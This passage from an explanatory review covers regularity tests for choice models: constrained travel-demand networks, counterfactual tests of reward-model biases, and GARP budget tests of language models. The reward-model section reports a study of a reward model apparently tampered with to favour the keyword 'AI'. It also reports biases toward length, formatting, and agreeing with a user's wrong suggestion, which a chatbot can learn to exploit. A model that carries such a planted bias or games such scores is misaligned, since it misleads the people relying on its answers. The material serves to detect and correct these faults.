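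A hard constraint makes wrong signs impossible, whereas a penalty only discourages them. Such a constraint is easy to add to TasteNet (Han et al., 2022), whose network takes a traveler's characteristics and outputs that person's time and cost coefficients for an ordinary logit. If b is the network's raw output for cost, the cost coefficient can be set to −ReLU(−b), which keeps b when it is negative and is zero otherwise, or to −exp(−b), which is always negative.

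Both versions guarantee that demand never rises with cost, but they performed very differently in the large Chicago sample:

| TasteNet's cost coefficient | Log-likelihood | Strong regularity | Weak regularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | −1438.3 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| ReLU | −1463.0 | 0.426 | 1.000 |
| Exponential | −1439.7 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

With the ReLU, the response to cost was falling for 42.6 percent of trips and rising for none. The model met the constraint by no longer responding to cost for the other 57.4 percent.

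A fault in training probably produced these zero coefficients. The unconstrained version found a falling response for 99.8 percent of the same trips, so these travelers were not indifferent to cost, and the constraint was not simply replacing positive coefficients with zeros. Once b is positive, a small change in b has no effect on the coefficient, so that traveler's data can no longer push b back below zero. Whether a coefficient gets stuck would then depend on the random starting point. The ReLU version's strong regularity did vary much more between trainings, with a standard deviation of 0.320, against 0.001 for the exponential version.

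For the unfamiliar London fares, suppressed wrong signs are a better explanation of the flat responses. The unconstrained TasteNet predicted that demand would rise with cost for about 66 percent of trips, and the ReLU version gave a flat response for 75 percent. In either case, a score of 1.000 on weak regularity is little evidence by itself of a sensible response to cost, since a model that ignored cost completely would also get it.

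### Networks that are monotone by construction

More flexible networks can also be built so that increasing an attribute always moves the prediction in the same direction. *Enhancing the Merger Simulation Toolkit with ML/AI* (2025), a paper on forecasting the effects of company mergers, describes two ways to do this. One restricts the network's weights and activation functions, and the other designs the network so that the relevant derivative always has the same sign.

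The first method works because chaining increasing functions gives another increasing function. If the weights on price are negative or zero and all later weights are positive or zero, a higher price can't raise the output. But with ordinary ReLUs, such a network can produce only convex curves, which flatten as the price rises, so it can't represent shoppers who tolerate small increases and then leave in large numbers.

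*Monodense Deep Neural Model for Determining Item Price Elasticity* (Garg, Yaswanth and colleagues, 2026) uses a layer that avoids this limitation. Some of its units have the convex ReLU shape, some have the same shape turned upside down, and others level off at both ends. The Walmart researchers trained the network on two years of retail sales and tested it on the following three months. The model lost much of its sensitivity to price when they fed in the price with everything else at the start of the network, so they introduced it near the end instead.

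The network's weighted forecast error was 30.9 percent, compared with 35.9 percent for a model built from decision trees and 36.1 percent for a regression method. This does not show that monotonicity improved the forecasts, because the tree model was also monotone in price. The regression method was not monotone and produced some positive elasticities, but its error was almost the same as the tree model's.

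The guarantee also covers only the sign of the elasticity. A monotone network trained on the ordinary grocery sales in the first section could still learn an elasticity far larger than the experimental one, because both are negative and so satisfy the constraint.

### Pretrained models for tables

The newest predictors, tabular foundation models, need hardly any fitting. Developers train the network once on many artificial tables. The user then supplies a table of past choices as context, and the model predicts new ones. Liu and Zhang applied TabPFN, a tabular foundation model, to household yogurt purchases. After they reorganized the data to show which household made each choice, TabPFN predicted better than the standard Bayesian method and ran 16 times faster. They still recommend classical models for predicting what would happen if a price changed.

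*Embedding Foundation Model Predictions in Discrete-Choice Models with Structural Guarantees* (2026), a later paper by Wang, Sun and colleagues, supports that advice. The researchers tested TabPFN and a similar model, Mitra, on a survey about wearable devices. Both predicted about 67 percent of choices correctly, against 62.8 percent for a logit. But when the researchers raised a device's price by 1 percent of its range, the predicted probability of choosing it fell in only 40.8 percent of cases for TabPFN and 45.6 percent for Mitra.

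Flat responses count as failures in this test, so these figures alone don't prove that demand rose. The evidence is clearer from a larger change, in which the researchers raised one option's cost by 10 percent in 14 scenarios across three datasets and its predicted market share increased in four of them. In the worst case, TabPFN predicted a gain of 4.4 percentage points, while the logit predicted a loss of 4.8. A single run can still be misleading, since refitting Mitra changed one small response in London from −0.06 to +0.24 points.

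The proposed remedy is to fit a logit with a negative cost coefficient, freeze it, and then add a correction based on the foundation model's predicted probabilities:

V = (frozen logit utility) + g(q),

where q contains those probabilities and g is a small network. On a Swiss travel survey, this raised accuracy for new respondents from 64.8 percent to between 70.5 and 71.6 percent, with a correct sign every time.

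The sign is always correct because the researchers hold q at its original value when they change the cost. With q fixed, the foundation model improves the forecast of who chooses what but doesn't affect the estimated price response, so the value of time is exactly the logit's. When they let q respond as well, the sign for driving in London was wrong again in 8 of 10 fits. Fitting the logit and the correction together also failed on the travel data, where the cost coefficient shrank to between a quarter and a third of its value as the correction took over its role. The hybrid is safer than the raw model for pricing questions, but it can't reveal an error in the logit's elasticity.

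### Networks that allow menu effects

The methods so far remove behavior that economists consider irregular. Wang, Cai and colleagues, whose network handled duplicate products better than a logit, deliberately allow some of it. Their network takes the whole menu as input, so it can violate regularity, the condition that adding an option never makes an existing one more likely to be chosen. This condition is separate from behavioral regularity, so a network could show a decoy effect and still predict that every price rise reduces demand.

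They demonstrated this with simulated versions of two famous experiments. In the first, the subscription experiment from the previous section, adding the print-only option raises the share choosing print and web together from 29 to 57 percent. The network predicted 28 and 55 percent, whereas the logit predicted 43 percent both times. In the second, people choose gamble A over B with probability 0.75, B over C with 0.75, and C over A with 0.80. These probabilities add up to 2.30, which violates the triangle condition. The network's predictions were within 0.01 of all three.

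These simulations show what the network can represent, not how real customers behave. Frederick and colleagues could not reproduce the subscription effect. The network's flexibility also requires a lot of data. When simulated shoppers followed a logit with 20 products, the network needed 100,000 choices to match a fitted logit, which had nearly reached its best score with 1,000.

### Training on consistent shoppers

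Economic theory can also enter a model through its training data. In *GARP-EFM*, Aguiar and Kashaev started with Chronos-2, an Amazon model that forecasts time series of any kind. They generated 50,000 artificial shoppers, each with 50 budgets to divide among three goods. For each budget, a program drew a random division of the money and redrew it if it violated GARP when combined with the shopper's earlier choices. Because of Afriat's theorem, they did not have to choose a formula for the shoppers' utility.

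The researchers fine-tuned a small part of Chronos-2 on these artificial histories. They then tested it on the 154 people from the three-good experiment, most of whom violated GARP. The model received each person's first 35 choices and all the prices, and forecast the bundles the person would choose next.

| Forecast horizon | Error before fine-tuning | Error after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
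| 1 choice | 20.53 | 14.09 | 31% |
| 5 choices | 16.97 | 14.04 | 17% |
| 10 choices | 16.83 | 13.92 | 17% |
| 15 choices | 17.29 | 14.23 | 18% |

The error is the average distance between the predicted and actual bundles. At the ten-choice horizon, fine-tuning improved the forecasts for 121 people and worsened them for 33.

It is not clear how much of the improvement comes from GARP. The artificial shoppers were consistent, but they also spent exactly 100 every time, as the real participants did, at prices typical of the experiment. Chronos-2 could have learned from them just that the same money buys less of a good when its price rises. It would have learned that from Becker's random shoppers too. The natural control is a second model fine-tuned on shoppers who divide the same budgets at random, without the GARP check. Aguiar and Kashaev include random bundles only as a benchmark forecast,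 so their experiment can't separate the two explanations.

Aguiar and Kashaev also find that the fine-tuned model predicts people with a higher CCEI better, with a correlation of 0.456. Inconsistent people's choices are probably harder for any model to predict, so this correlation doesn't show that the method makes forecasts for them worse. Testing that would require comparing each person's CCEI with the change in forecast error. Aguiar and Kashaev recommend applying the fine-tuned model to everyone instead of screening people by CCEI. They prefer artificial data to Andrews's proposal of adding a GARP penalty during training, partly because someone has to choose the penalty's strength.

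### When a constraint helps and when it erases behavior

A rationality constraint can improve forecasts of imperfectly rational people because it removes random errors from the model. If most travelers dislike higher costs and the sample is small, a rising section of the demand curve is more likely to be noise than a real preference. The constraint can also help at prices outside the data, where a model without it often extrapolates along an arbitrary straight line. The Chicago results fit this explanation, since the penalty improved the fit by about 2 percent with 1,000 trips and 8 percent at unfamiliar costs, but only 0.6 percent in the large random sample.

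The constraint does harm when demand really does rise with price over some range and the data are good enough to show it. The catalog experiments described earlier found higher demand at $49 than at $44 or $54. Suppose sales at the three prices were 100, 130 and 100. The curve that fits these numbers with the least squared error, without ever rising, is 115, 115 and 100. It overstates sales at $44 and understates them at $49, which hides the effect of the $49 price. More data would not fix this, because the constraint rules out the true curve.

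Feng and colleagues think their penalized network may have outperformed the constrained TasteNet partly because some travelers really respond irregularly at certain prices. Their results don't establish this, since the two models also differ in architecture. Within TasteNet, the penalty and the exponential constraint gave nearly the same fit in the large Chicago sample, −1438.4 and −1439.7. If real irregularities had been common there, the constraint should have worsened the fit more.

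A better check is to fit the same network with and without the constraint, and compare the two versions' forecasts on choices made at randomized prices. If the constrained version does worse around the same prices in repeated samples, the bump is probably real. Whether to keep it depends on the forecast's purpose. A catalog company deciding between $44 and $49 needs the bump, but a city extrapolating to a toll nobody has yet paid should usually impose the constraint and confirm that predicted demand still changes with the toll.

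## Reward models: changing one feature of an answer

A tester can check how a network responds to the cost of driving by changing the number in the cost column. A reward model scores text, which has no columns for correctness, length, tone or formatting, so the tester has to rewrite the answer to change one of these.

### How a reward model learns to score

Developers fit the model to people's choices between pairs of answers. If m is the preferred answer's score minus the other's, training minimizes the average of

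−log σ(m),

which comes from the Bradley–Terry model. A margin of 2 adds 0.13 to the total, while a margin of −2 adds 2.13.

A developer can use a reward model's scores to train a chatbot, or have the chatbot write many answers to one prompt and keep the one with the highest score. Either way, features that raise the score become more common in the chatbot's answers, whether or not people care about them.

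The formula doesn't include people's reasons for preferring an answer. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs of answers from a data set behind many open reward models. When only one answer in a pair used list-style formatting, people chose that answer 65.5 percent of the time. The lists may have helped readers, or better answers may just have happened to contain more lists. We can't tell which from the labels alone, just as we couldn't separate the effects of time and fare using metered taxi trips.

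### Two demands on the score

The two demands are the ones from the first section: the score should respond to relevant features and ignore irrelevant ones. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* expresses them with counterfactuals. Let C₁, …, C_ℓ be the features of an answer that matter for question Q, such as factual accuracy, and let u stand for all the outside circumstances that produced the answer A(u). The counterfactual

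A(u; Cⱼ ← c)

is the answer that the same circumstances would have produced with feature Cⱼ set to c. The model's response to the change is R(Q, A(u; Cⱼ ← c)) − R(Q, A(u)), where R is the score.

Under this definition, a change includes its consequences. For example, adding a missing step to a proof makes the proof longer, and the extra length counts as part of the change.

As an invented example, suppose someone asks how many days a leap year has. The preferred answer is "366", with a bold heading and a friendly closing line. The rejected answer is a plain "365", which scores 1.2.

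| Version of the preferred answer | Score | Margin over the rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| "366" changed to "365" | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| Heading and closing line removed | 0.9 | −0.3 |

This model fails both requirements. The first edit makes the answer wrong but barely changes its score, and the second reverses the ranking without changing the content. Testing only the original pair would miss both failures, because the model ranks the correct answer first there.

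### Training on degraded and upgraded answers

Crome, the method in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, trains a reward model on answers paired with rewritten versions of them. A large language model lists the features that matter for a question, then rewrites good answers to make one of those features worse and bad answers to make one better. The reward model learns to give the better version in each pair the higher score.

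For the second demand, Crome attaches a pair of answers to an unrelated question. Two summaries of a Renaissance comedy are equally useless to a programmer asking about data cables, so they should tie, however much they differ in length or style. For such pairs, training adds the penalty

−½ [log σ(d) + log σ(−d)],

which is smallest when the score difference d is zero. (The paper's full formula puts the wrong sign in front of this term, which would push the scores apart.) Nobody has to list the irrelevant features in advance.

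The researchers compared Crome with ordinary training and with RRM, an earlier method that also mixes in answers to other questions. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each model ranked the better answer first. RewardBench is a standard set of such pairs, and reWordBench applies changes that should preserve meaning, such as paraphrases and odd punctuation.

| Test | Ordinary training | RRM | Crome |
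|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 81.2 | 82.5 | 87.8 |
| reWordBench | 60.0 | 64.7 | 73.1 |
| RewardBench pairs whose better answer is at least 100 tokens shorter | 63.5 | 67.7 | 83.2 |

The last row suggests that Crome relies much less on length, but the two answers in each pair also differ in content, so the row doesn't isolate the effect of length. On reWordBench, Crome beat RRM on 21 of the 23 kinds of change but did 31 points worse on the one that appends code, which the average doesn't show.

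Much of the improvement depends on the quality of the rewrites. When a smaller language model, Gemma-3-27B, chose the features and wrote the edits, the reWordBench score was 67.9. The results in the table come from models that read both answers together. With models that score each answer separately, Crome led RRM on RewardBench by 2.0 points instead of 5.3, and it did worse than RRM on the harder chat questions.

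### Measuring reliance on surface features

*DynaCF* uses edited answers to decide how much each training pair should count. Fixed rules strip headings and bullets from the preferred answer, cut repetition, or replace confident wording with neutral wording. If the original margin is m and the margin after edit k is mₖ, the sensitivity of the pair is

s = average of |m − mₖ| + μ × share of edits with mₖ < 0,

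where μ sets the extra charge for a reversed ranking. The pair's weight in training is 1 − s, but never less than 0.1.

Suppose a pair has a margin of 0.5 and three edits change it to 0.4, 0.3 and −0.1. The average change is 0.3, and one of the three edits reverses the ranking. With μ = 0.3, the sensitivity is 0.4 and the pair gets a weight of 0.6. The pair's label may be correct, but the pair counts for less because the model currently ranks it correctly partly for the wrong reason.

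The gains were largest on the hard part of the RM-Bench benchmark, where surface features are a poor guide to quality. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 50.0 percent for a model with 4 billion parameters and from 49.8 to 54.4 percent for one with 8 billion. Random guessing would get about 50 percent, so the smaller model only improved from below chance to chance level. On the newer RewardBench2, the larger model's overall score hardly changed, rising from 67.9 to 68.0.

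The smaller model's overall RM-Bench score also depended on when the researchers measured sensitivity. It was 69.0 with ordinary training, 66.4 when they measured sensitivity only once, before training, and 73.1 when they measured it throughout. Their explanation for the lower score is that an untrained model has not yet learned the shortcuts that the edits are meant to detect.

### Testing an explanation in both directions

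Fixed rules can only find shortcuts that somebody has already thought of. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to propose features that explain the gap between two answers' scores. Another language model adds the feature to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one, and the reward model rescores both. An explanation passes if adding the feature raises the score and removing it lowers the score.

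One prompt was "Why can cattle fly?", and the proposed feature was answering directly before giving context. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start of the weaker answer raised its score from 0.30 to 3.03, although the rest of the answer still suggested that cattle might have wings. In the stronger answer, moving the direct statement to a later sentence lowered the score from 7.06 to 5.75.

In another example, a reward model responded to the appearance of reasoning. It scored two wrong answers to the equation 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, whose solution is v = −1. One answer worked through numbered steps to v = 24 and scored 4.81, while the other gave only v = 4 and scored 2.39. Adding a step-by-step explanation to the short answer raised its score by 1.31, and removing the steps from the long one lowered its score by 3.59.

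For each of three reward models, the best trained explainer's explanations passed both tests 41 to 48 percent of the time, compared with 35 to 38 percent for GPT-4o without this training. About a quarter would pass both tests if edits moved scores up or down at random, so the explanations are informative, but more than half fail at least one test.

He and colleagues also used the method to find six suspicious features, such as padding and needlessly formal language. They added these features to rejected answers and trained the reward models to keep ranking those answers lower. On a test of resistance to such tricks, one model's score rose from 70.2 to 78.7 percent. But training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2 percent, so the targeted examples account for only about 2.5 of the 8.5 points.

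### When the rewrite changes something else

The main objection to all these tests is that a language model asked to change one feature usually changes others. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *RATE* with a feature that shouldn't matter, whether a film review begins with a vowel. They added typos to the reviews that began with a vowel, and when they asked GPT-4o to change only the opening, it also corrected the typos.

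| Version of one review | Begins with a vowel | Typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewritten | No | No | −5.6 |
| Rewritten again | Yes | No | −5.6 |

When the original is compared with the first rewrite, beginning with a vowel appears to lower the score by two points. The researchers therefore rewrite the answer a second time, restoring the feature being tested to its original state, and compare the two rewrites. Both have corrected spelling, so the difference in score is zero. Across many reviews, this estimate stayed near zero however many typos the researchers added, while the single-rewrite estimate became increasingly wrong.

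To see why this works, suppose the score is g(W) + h(ξ), where W is the feature under test and ξ is everything that the rewriter disturbs by accident. The difference between the rewrites is

g(1) − g(0) + h(ξ₂) − h(ξ₁).

The method assumes that the accidental changes follow the same distribution in both directions of the rewrite, and that their effect on the score is additive with that of W. The h terms then cancel on average, leaving only the effect of W.

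The first assumption is doubtful for length. Shortening an answer can delete facts, and a rewriter asked to lengthen it again may be unable to restore them and may add padding instead. The second rewrite would then be as long as the original but less informative, so the test would measure the effect of padding. The tester may want to measure that, but it is different from the effect of length in the original answers.

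*DynaCF* also reduces the problem, by using rules that make predictable edits and rejecting any edit that shares too few words with the original. But the required overlap is only 55 percent for ordinary chat answers, and this check wouldn't detect a missing "not". In a different method by He and colleagues, a language model first quotes the passage that shows the feature, then edits around it. This raised the average score for removals from 8.0 to 9.3 on a ten-point scale for clean edits. The model that wrote the edits also gave these scores, but a second judge gave similar ones, 8.4 and 9.2.

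Crome pairs two answers with an unrelated question. Neither answer is useful there, so this method doesn't need a faithful rewrite. Its researchers also tried labeling paraphrases as ties, but an earlier version of *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* warns that paraphrasing can accidentally change important content.

A tester can also score the same pairs with other reward models. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) examined a reward model suspected of favoring answers that contained the keyword "AI". A language model wrote answers to 1,000 prompts with and without the keyword. The suspect model gave the versions with the keyword an average score of 5.84, compared with 5.23 for those without, and favored the version with the keyword 76.9 percent of the time. Because a language model wrote both versions, those with the keyword could also have been better in other ways. But four outside reward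 models more often favored the versions without it, which makes that explanation unlikely.

### Length, hedging and style

Length is the best-known bias of reward models, but its size depends on how it is measured. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites studies from 2020 to 2026 in which longer answers got higher scores. Reber and colleagues found a much smaller effect when they tested several leading models with double rewriting than when they simply compared long and short answers. They conclude that length bias may be mainly an artifact of such simple comparisons. Both findings can be true, because longer answers can score higher for containing more useful material.

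Some newer models have the opposite bias, against long answers. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school math problems. They paired incorrect answers with correct ones averaging 171 words, and then with wordier versions of the same correct answers averaging 477. The correct answers should win equally often in both cases. An older model preferred the correct answers much more often when they were wordy, while several newer ones preferred them less often, sometimes ranking a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data that developers had selected to remove the old bias. Nearly tripling an answer's length might also introduce mistakes, which would justify part of the penalty.

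A correction for length can easily penalize long answers too much. A simple baseline in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) subtracts 0.001 points per character, so an answer loses one point for every thousand characters, whether they contain padding or a necessary proof. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee instead train on pairs that separate the quality of the content from its wordiness.

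For hedging, the edit is much cleaner. Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of an answer and left the answer itself unchanged. They argue that a model able to do the task should satisfy

r(correct) ≥ r(correct, hedged) ≥ r(wrong, hedged) ≥ r(wrong).

All five models violated the last inequality, scoring confident wrong answers above hedged ones more often than not. Hedging the correct answer also reduced their accuracy by an average of 22.6 percent. The ordering involves a judgment about what readers need, but rewarding confidence in a wrong answer is hard to defend.

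Many matters of style can be judged only by what people prefer. Bharadwaj and colleagues used double rewriting to create 100 pairs of answers for each of five features, and had three people judge each pair. Preference models favored the more structured answer 89.5 percent of the time, but people liked the structure too, so the reward models among them disagreed with the human majority on only about 15 percent of these pairs. For vagueness and jargon, they disagreed more than 50 percent of the time, which is worse than chance. A large response to formatting can therefore be reasonable if the model is supposed to match people's preferences, but the size of the response alone doesn't show whether it is reasonable.

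### What a single score guarantees

For a fixed prompt, a reward model that scores each answer separately automatically satisfies transitivity, IIA and regularity, for the reasons given in the section on random utility. De Peuter and colleagues point out that it therefore can't reproduce the decoy effects people show.

Models that read two answers together are not guaranteed to rank answers consistently. They could favor A over B, B over C and C over A, or change their preference when the two answers swap places, so a tester needs to check for both.

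A reward model that counted the letter "e" in each answer would satisfy all three axioms. It could rank a worse answer above one that is better in every respect, and many irrelevant edits would change its scores.

A single ranking is also guaranteed only within one prompt. Training uses only score differences within a prompt, so a score of 5 on one prompt can't be compared with a 3 on another. The ranking can also change when the prompt does. Fein and colleagues took questions on which a reward model gave the correct answer the highest score, then added a wrong suggestion from the user to the prompt. With the suggestion added, the five models scored the user's wrong answer above the correct one in 24 to 63 percent of cases.

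## Budget tests of language models

When a language model divides a budget between two goods at known prices, a tester can check its choices against GARP, just as with a person's choices. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) ran the first large test of this kind on GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model that then powered ChatGPT.

For each question, Chen and colleagues gave the model 100 points to divide between two goods and stated in the prompt how much of each good a point would buy. They drew the prices at random, asked 25 questions per run, and calculated each run's CCEI. The four pairs of goods were two investments of which only one would pay out, money today and money in a month, money for the model and money for a stranger, and meat and tomatoes. They did 100 runs for each pair, for a total of 10,000 choices. They also recruited 347 Americans for a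 parallel experiment.

| Average CCEI | Two investments | Today or in a month | Self or stranger | Meat or tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.980 | 0.985 | 0.967 | 0.963 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| GPT-3.5, prices reworded | 0.901 | 0.884 | 0.698 | 0.894 |
| GPT-3.5, eleven options | 0.843 | 0.908 | 0.871 | 0.780 |

Raising the temperature did not change the scores, and neither did telling the model to act as a person of a particular age, gender, education or ethnicity. The scores fell in the two variations in the last two rows. In one, the prompt gave the number of points that one unit cost instead of the number of units that one point bought. In the other, the model had to pick one of eleven bundles from the budget line. People's scores also fell under these changes, but by less. Random choosers average about 0.72 on these budgets, so with reworded prices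 the model divided money between itself and a stranger no more consistently than a random chooser.

The answers to one comprehension question suggest what went wrong. When each point bought 80 cents today or 20 cents in a month, GPT-3.5 put 75 of its 100 points into today. When the prompt gave the same prices as 1.25 points per dollar today and 5 points per dollar in a month, it put only 40 points into today. The budget was identical, but the model chose $60 today and $5 in a month the first time, and $32 today and $12 in a month the second.

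The demand data suggest that this was a general problem. Chen and colleagues correlated the relative price of the two goods with the relative amounts bought. Someone who ignored prices and always split the points equally would score −1, because of the budget effect that Becker described. GPT-3.5 scored between −0.95 and −0.99 with the original wording. With the reworded prices it scored −0.05 for investments and +0.27 for sharing with a stranger, so it tended to put more points into whichever good was more expensive. Chen and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar wording made the model fall back on common phrases like "50-50 split". That can't be the whole explanation, because always splitting the points equally would satisfy GARP.

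### One rule for four kinds of goods

Chen and colleagues also estimated the utility function behind the choices. For meat and tomatoes it has the form

U = [α·x₁^ρ + (1 − α)·x₂^ρ]^(1/ρ),

where α is the weight on the first good and ρ describes how readily the chooser substitutes one good for the other. For GPT-3.5, both estimates came out close to 0.5 for all four pairs of goods. If both are exactly 0.5, the best choice is to divide the points in proportion to what a point buys. At 0.8 units of one good or 0.2 of the other, that means 80 points and 20 points, which is the division GPT-3.5 gave when a comprehension question asked about itself and a stranger at those rates.

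A single calculation therefore nearly reproduces the model's choices in all four domains. People's choices varied much more. They put a weight of 0.735 on their own money against a stranger's, compared with the model's 0.512, and when choosing between dates they put nearly the whole budget into whichever date paid more.

Anyone who follows the proportional rule satisfies GARP, whatever their reason. But it would be odd to have the same tastes about a stranger's income as about tomatoes. It seems more likely that GPT-3.5 responded to the numbers in the prompt and largely ignored what they stood for, which would also explain why rewording the numbers worsened its results so much.

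### How demanding the test was

The test was very demanding by the usual benchmark, because 99.9 percent of simulated random choosers violated GARP. Chen and colleagues also tried a second benchmark. They created 10,000 artificial choosers, drawing 25 choices for each at random from the model's actual choices, and did the same with the human data.

| Share satisfying GARP | Two investments | Today or in a month | Self or stranger | Meat or tomatoes |
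|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual GPT-3.5 runs | 95% | 89% | 81% | 92% |
| Mixtures of GPT-3.5's choices | 92.1% | 73.7% | 74.0% | 91.5% |
| Mixtures of people's choices | 4.6% | 3.4% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The test rejected only 7.9 to 26.3 percent of the artificial choosers made by mixing choices from GPT-3.5's 100 runs. The same test rejected almost all of those made by mixing choices from different people, so the budgets do not explain the low rates. The rates are low because the runs were nearly interchangeable, as one might expect at a temperature of 0, so they are better treated as 100 measurements of one chooser than as a sample of 100 choosers.

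For meat and tomatoes, real runs passed only half a percentage point more often than random mixtures of answers from those runs. Almost any 25 of the model's answers fitted together, so it could pass without keeping its choices within a run consistent with one another. The test was hard for a random chooser to pass but very easy for anything that applies one fixed formula. For example, a short program that split the points in any fixed proportion would score a perfect 1.000.

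The design also used only two goods, so it could not reveal cycles like the earlier one among apples, beans and carrots. Its 25 budgets were few for a model that can answer thousands. Andrews suggests that richer settings would make such tests more useful for language models.

### Later models and assigned roles

GPT-3.5 is now several generations old. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, repeated the investment and sharing tasks with four newer models, again with 25 budgets and 100 runs. These are the average CCEIs for investments:

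| | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One question at a time | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.953 | 0.980 |
| All 25 questions in one prompt | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.841 | 0.739 |
| 21 fixed options | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.853 | 0.902 |

The two large models did not show GPT-3.5's difficulty with fixed options, but the two small ones did. Qwen scored close to a random chooser when it had to answer everything at once. Wang and colleagues varied the roles, the dialogue, the answer format and the size of the stakes, but not the wording of the prices, so their results don't show whether the large models share GPT-3.5's weakness with price wording.

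Assigned roles, including occupations, made no significant difference to the CCEI of any of the four models. This conflicts with *Economic Rationality under Specialization* (Wen, 2025), which gave OpenAI's o1-mini similar budgets and told it to act as a specialist. The paper reports an average CCEI of 0.127 for a biotechnology expert and 0.298 for an economist, compared with 0.916 and 0.850 for two versions without a specialty.

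Wen's figures are hard to believe. On the budgets of Chen and colleagues, the lowest possible CCEI is 0.1, because the amount a point buys never varies by more than a factor of ten. To average 0.127 on budgets like those, a chooser would have to repeatedly put nearly all the points into the worse buy, which is far less consistent than choosing at random. Wen's table also lists the GPT-3.5 result of Chen and colleagues as 0.873, although they reported at least 0.997. An error in processing the data seems more likely than a biotechnology expert choosing almost as inconsistently as possible.

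### Budgets for moral opinions

Seror (2024), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, applied the same idea to moral questions. Each of 39 models rated its agreement with five statements from 0 to 5, such as that it is acceptable to withhold the truth to spare someone's feelings, or to use personal data without consent if society benefits. A "price" limited which ratings the model could combine. In one kind of round, the ratings had to satisfy

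2q₁ + q₂ + q₃ + q₄ + q₅ = 12,

so one more point of agreement with the first statement cost two points of agreement elsewhere. Since more agreement isn't always better, other rounds measured some of the ratings downward from 5. Each model went through 160 such rounds, picking one of 100 randomly drawn combinations each time.

Seror compared each model's CCEI with those of 1,000 random choosers facing the same menus, rather than requiring the model to satisfy GARP exactly. Seven of the 39 models scored higher than at least 95 percent of the random choosers, and the other 32 were not clearly different from random. If all 39 had chosen at random, about two would have scored that high, so a few models probably did have fairly stable preferences over these answers, as Seror concludes.

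These failures don't prove that the 32 models lacked stable moral views. A menu of 100 lists of five digits is hard to read, and the random draw could leave out the answer a consistent chooser would want, which forces violations. Several models picked "Option 1" every time. Given how much the answer format affected small models in the budget tests, it could explain many of these failures.

### Checks that need no labels

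Evaluating a model usually requires either correct answers or human judgments. Testing it against GARP requires neither, because the test compares the model's choices only with one another. Andrews wants to apply this kind of test more widely, using other "if and only if" results like Afriat's, which decision theorists call representation theorems.

In this procedure, the tester generates artificial choice problems, collects the model's answers, and calculates a penalty that is zero when some objective can explain all the answers. A developer can report the penalty as a test result or add it to the training loss. Andrews develops the procedure for probabilities, budgets and choices under uncertainty, but doesn't train or test a model.

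**Probabilities.** Bruno de Finetti proved that stated probabilities are coherent if and only if nobody can construct a Dutch book against them. A Dutch book is a combination of bets that makes the model lose whatever happens. If the model gives event i the probability pᵢ, a bettor who stakes bᵢ on it gains bᵢ(1 − pᵢ) if the event happens and loses bᵢpᵢ if it doesn't. A negative stake is a bet against the event. The penalty is the largest profit the bettor can guarantee when the absolute values of the stakes add up to at most 1.

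Suppose a model assigns a 60 percent chance to rain tomorrow and a 50 percent chance to no rain. The bettor stakes −0.5 on each. If it rains, the bets yield −0.2 + 0.25 = 0.05, and if it stays dry they yield 0.3 − 0.25 = 0.05. No other stakes guarantee more, so the penalty is 0.05. This is also the smallest adjustment that would make the forecast coherent, by lowering each probability by 0.05 to 55 and 45 percent. The tester can calculate the penalty without waiting for tomorrow's weather. Andrews reports that Paleka and colleagues found substantial violations of this kind in language models' forecasts in 2025, and that consistency predicted accuracy.

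The penalty in budget tests is 1 − CCEI. The CCEI can miss a GARP violation when two bundles cost exactly the same, as (2, 4) and (6, 0) did in the earlier example at prices (1, 1). If the second good had cost $0.99 instead of $1, the CCEI would have been 0.993, revealing the violation. If it had cost $1.01, (2, 4) would have been too expensive and there would have been no violation. The problem arises only when the price is exactly $1, so randomly drawn prices avoid it.

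Andrews's general proof works the same way. Without exact ties, every step in a circle of preferences is strict, so the circle remains when the tester shrinks all the budgets slightly, and the CCEI must be below 1. The proof assumes that each choice depends only on the current prices and budget. A model that can see its earlier rounds, as in the main experiment of Wang and colleagues, could in principle pick a bundle exactly on an earlier budget line, so asking each question in a fresh conversation is safer.

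**Choices under uncertainty.** A model could state coherent probabilities and satisfy GARP but still fail to combine beliefs and preferences sensibly. Federico Echenique and Kota Saito found the appropriate test in 2015. Suppose a model has $50 to spend on tickets that pay $1 if it rains and tickets that pay $1 if it stays dry:

| Price of a rain ticket | Price of a dry ticket | Rain tickets bought | Dry tickets bought |
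|---|---|---|---|
| $0.60 | $0.40 | 60 | 35 |
| $0.40 | $0.60 | 56 | 46 |

These purchases satisfy GARP, because the second basket would have cost $52 at the first prices. But the model bought more rain tickets and fewer dry ones when rain tickets were more expensive. No expected-utility maximizer with a fixed belief about rain would do that, provided an extra dollar is never worth more to someone who already has more. For such a buyer,

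price of rain ticket / price of dry ticket = μ·u′(rain payoff) / [(1 − μ)·u′(dry payoff)],

where μ is the believed chance of rain and u′ is the value of an extra dollar. The first basket has a higher rain payoff and a lower dry payoff, so the right-hand side should be no larger than for the second basket. The price ratio, however, was 1.5 for the first and 0.67 for the second.

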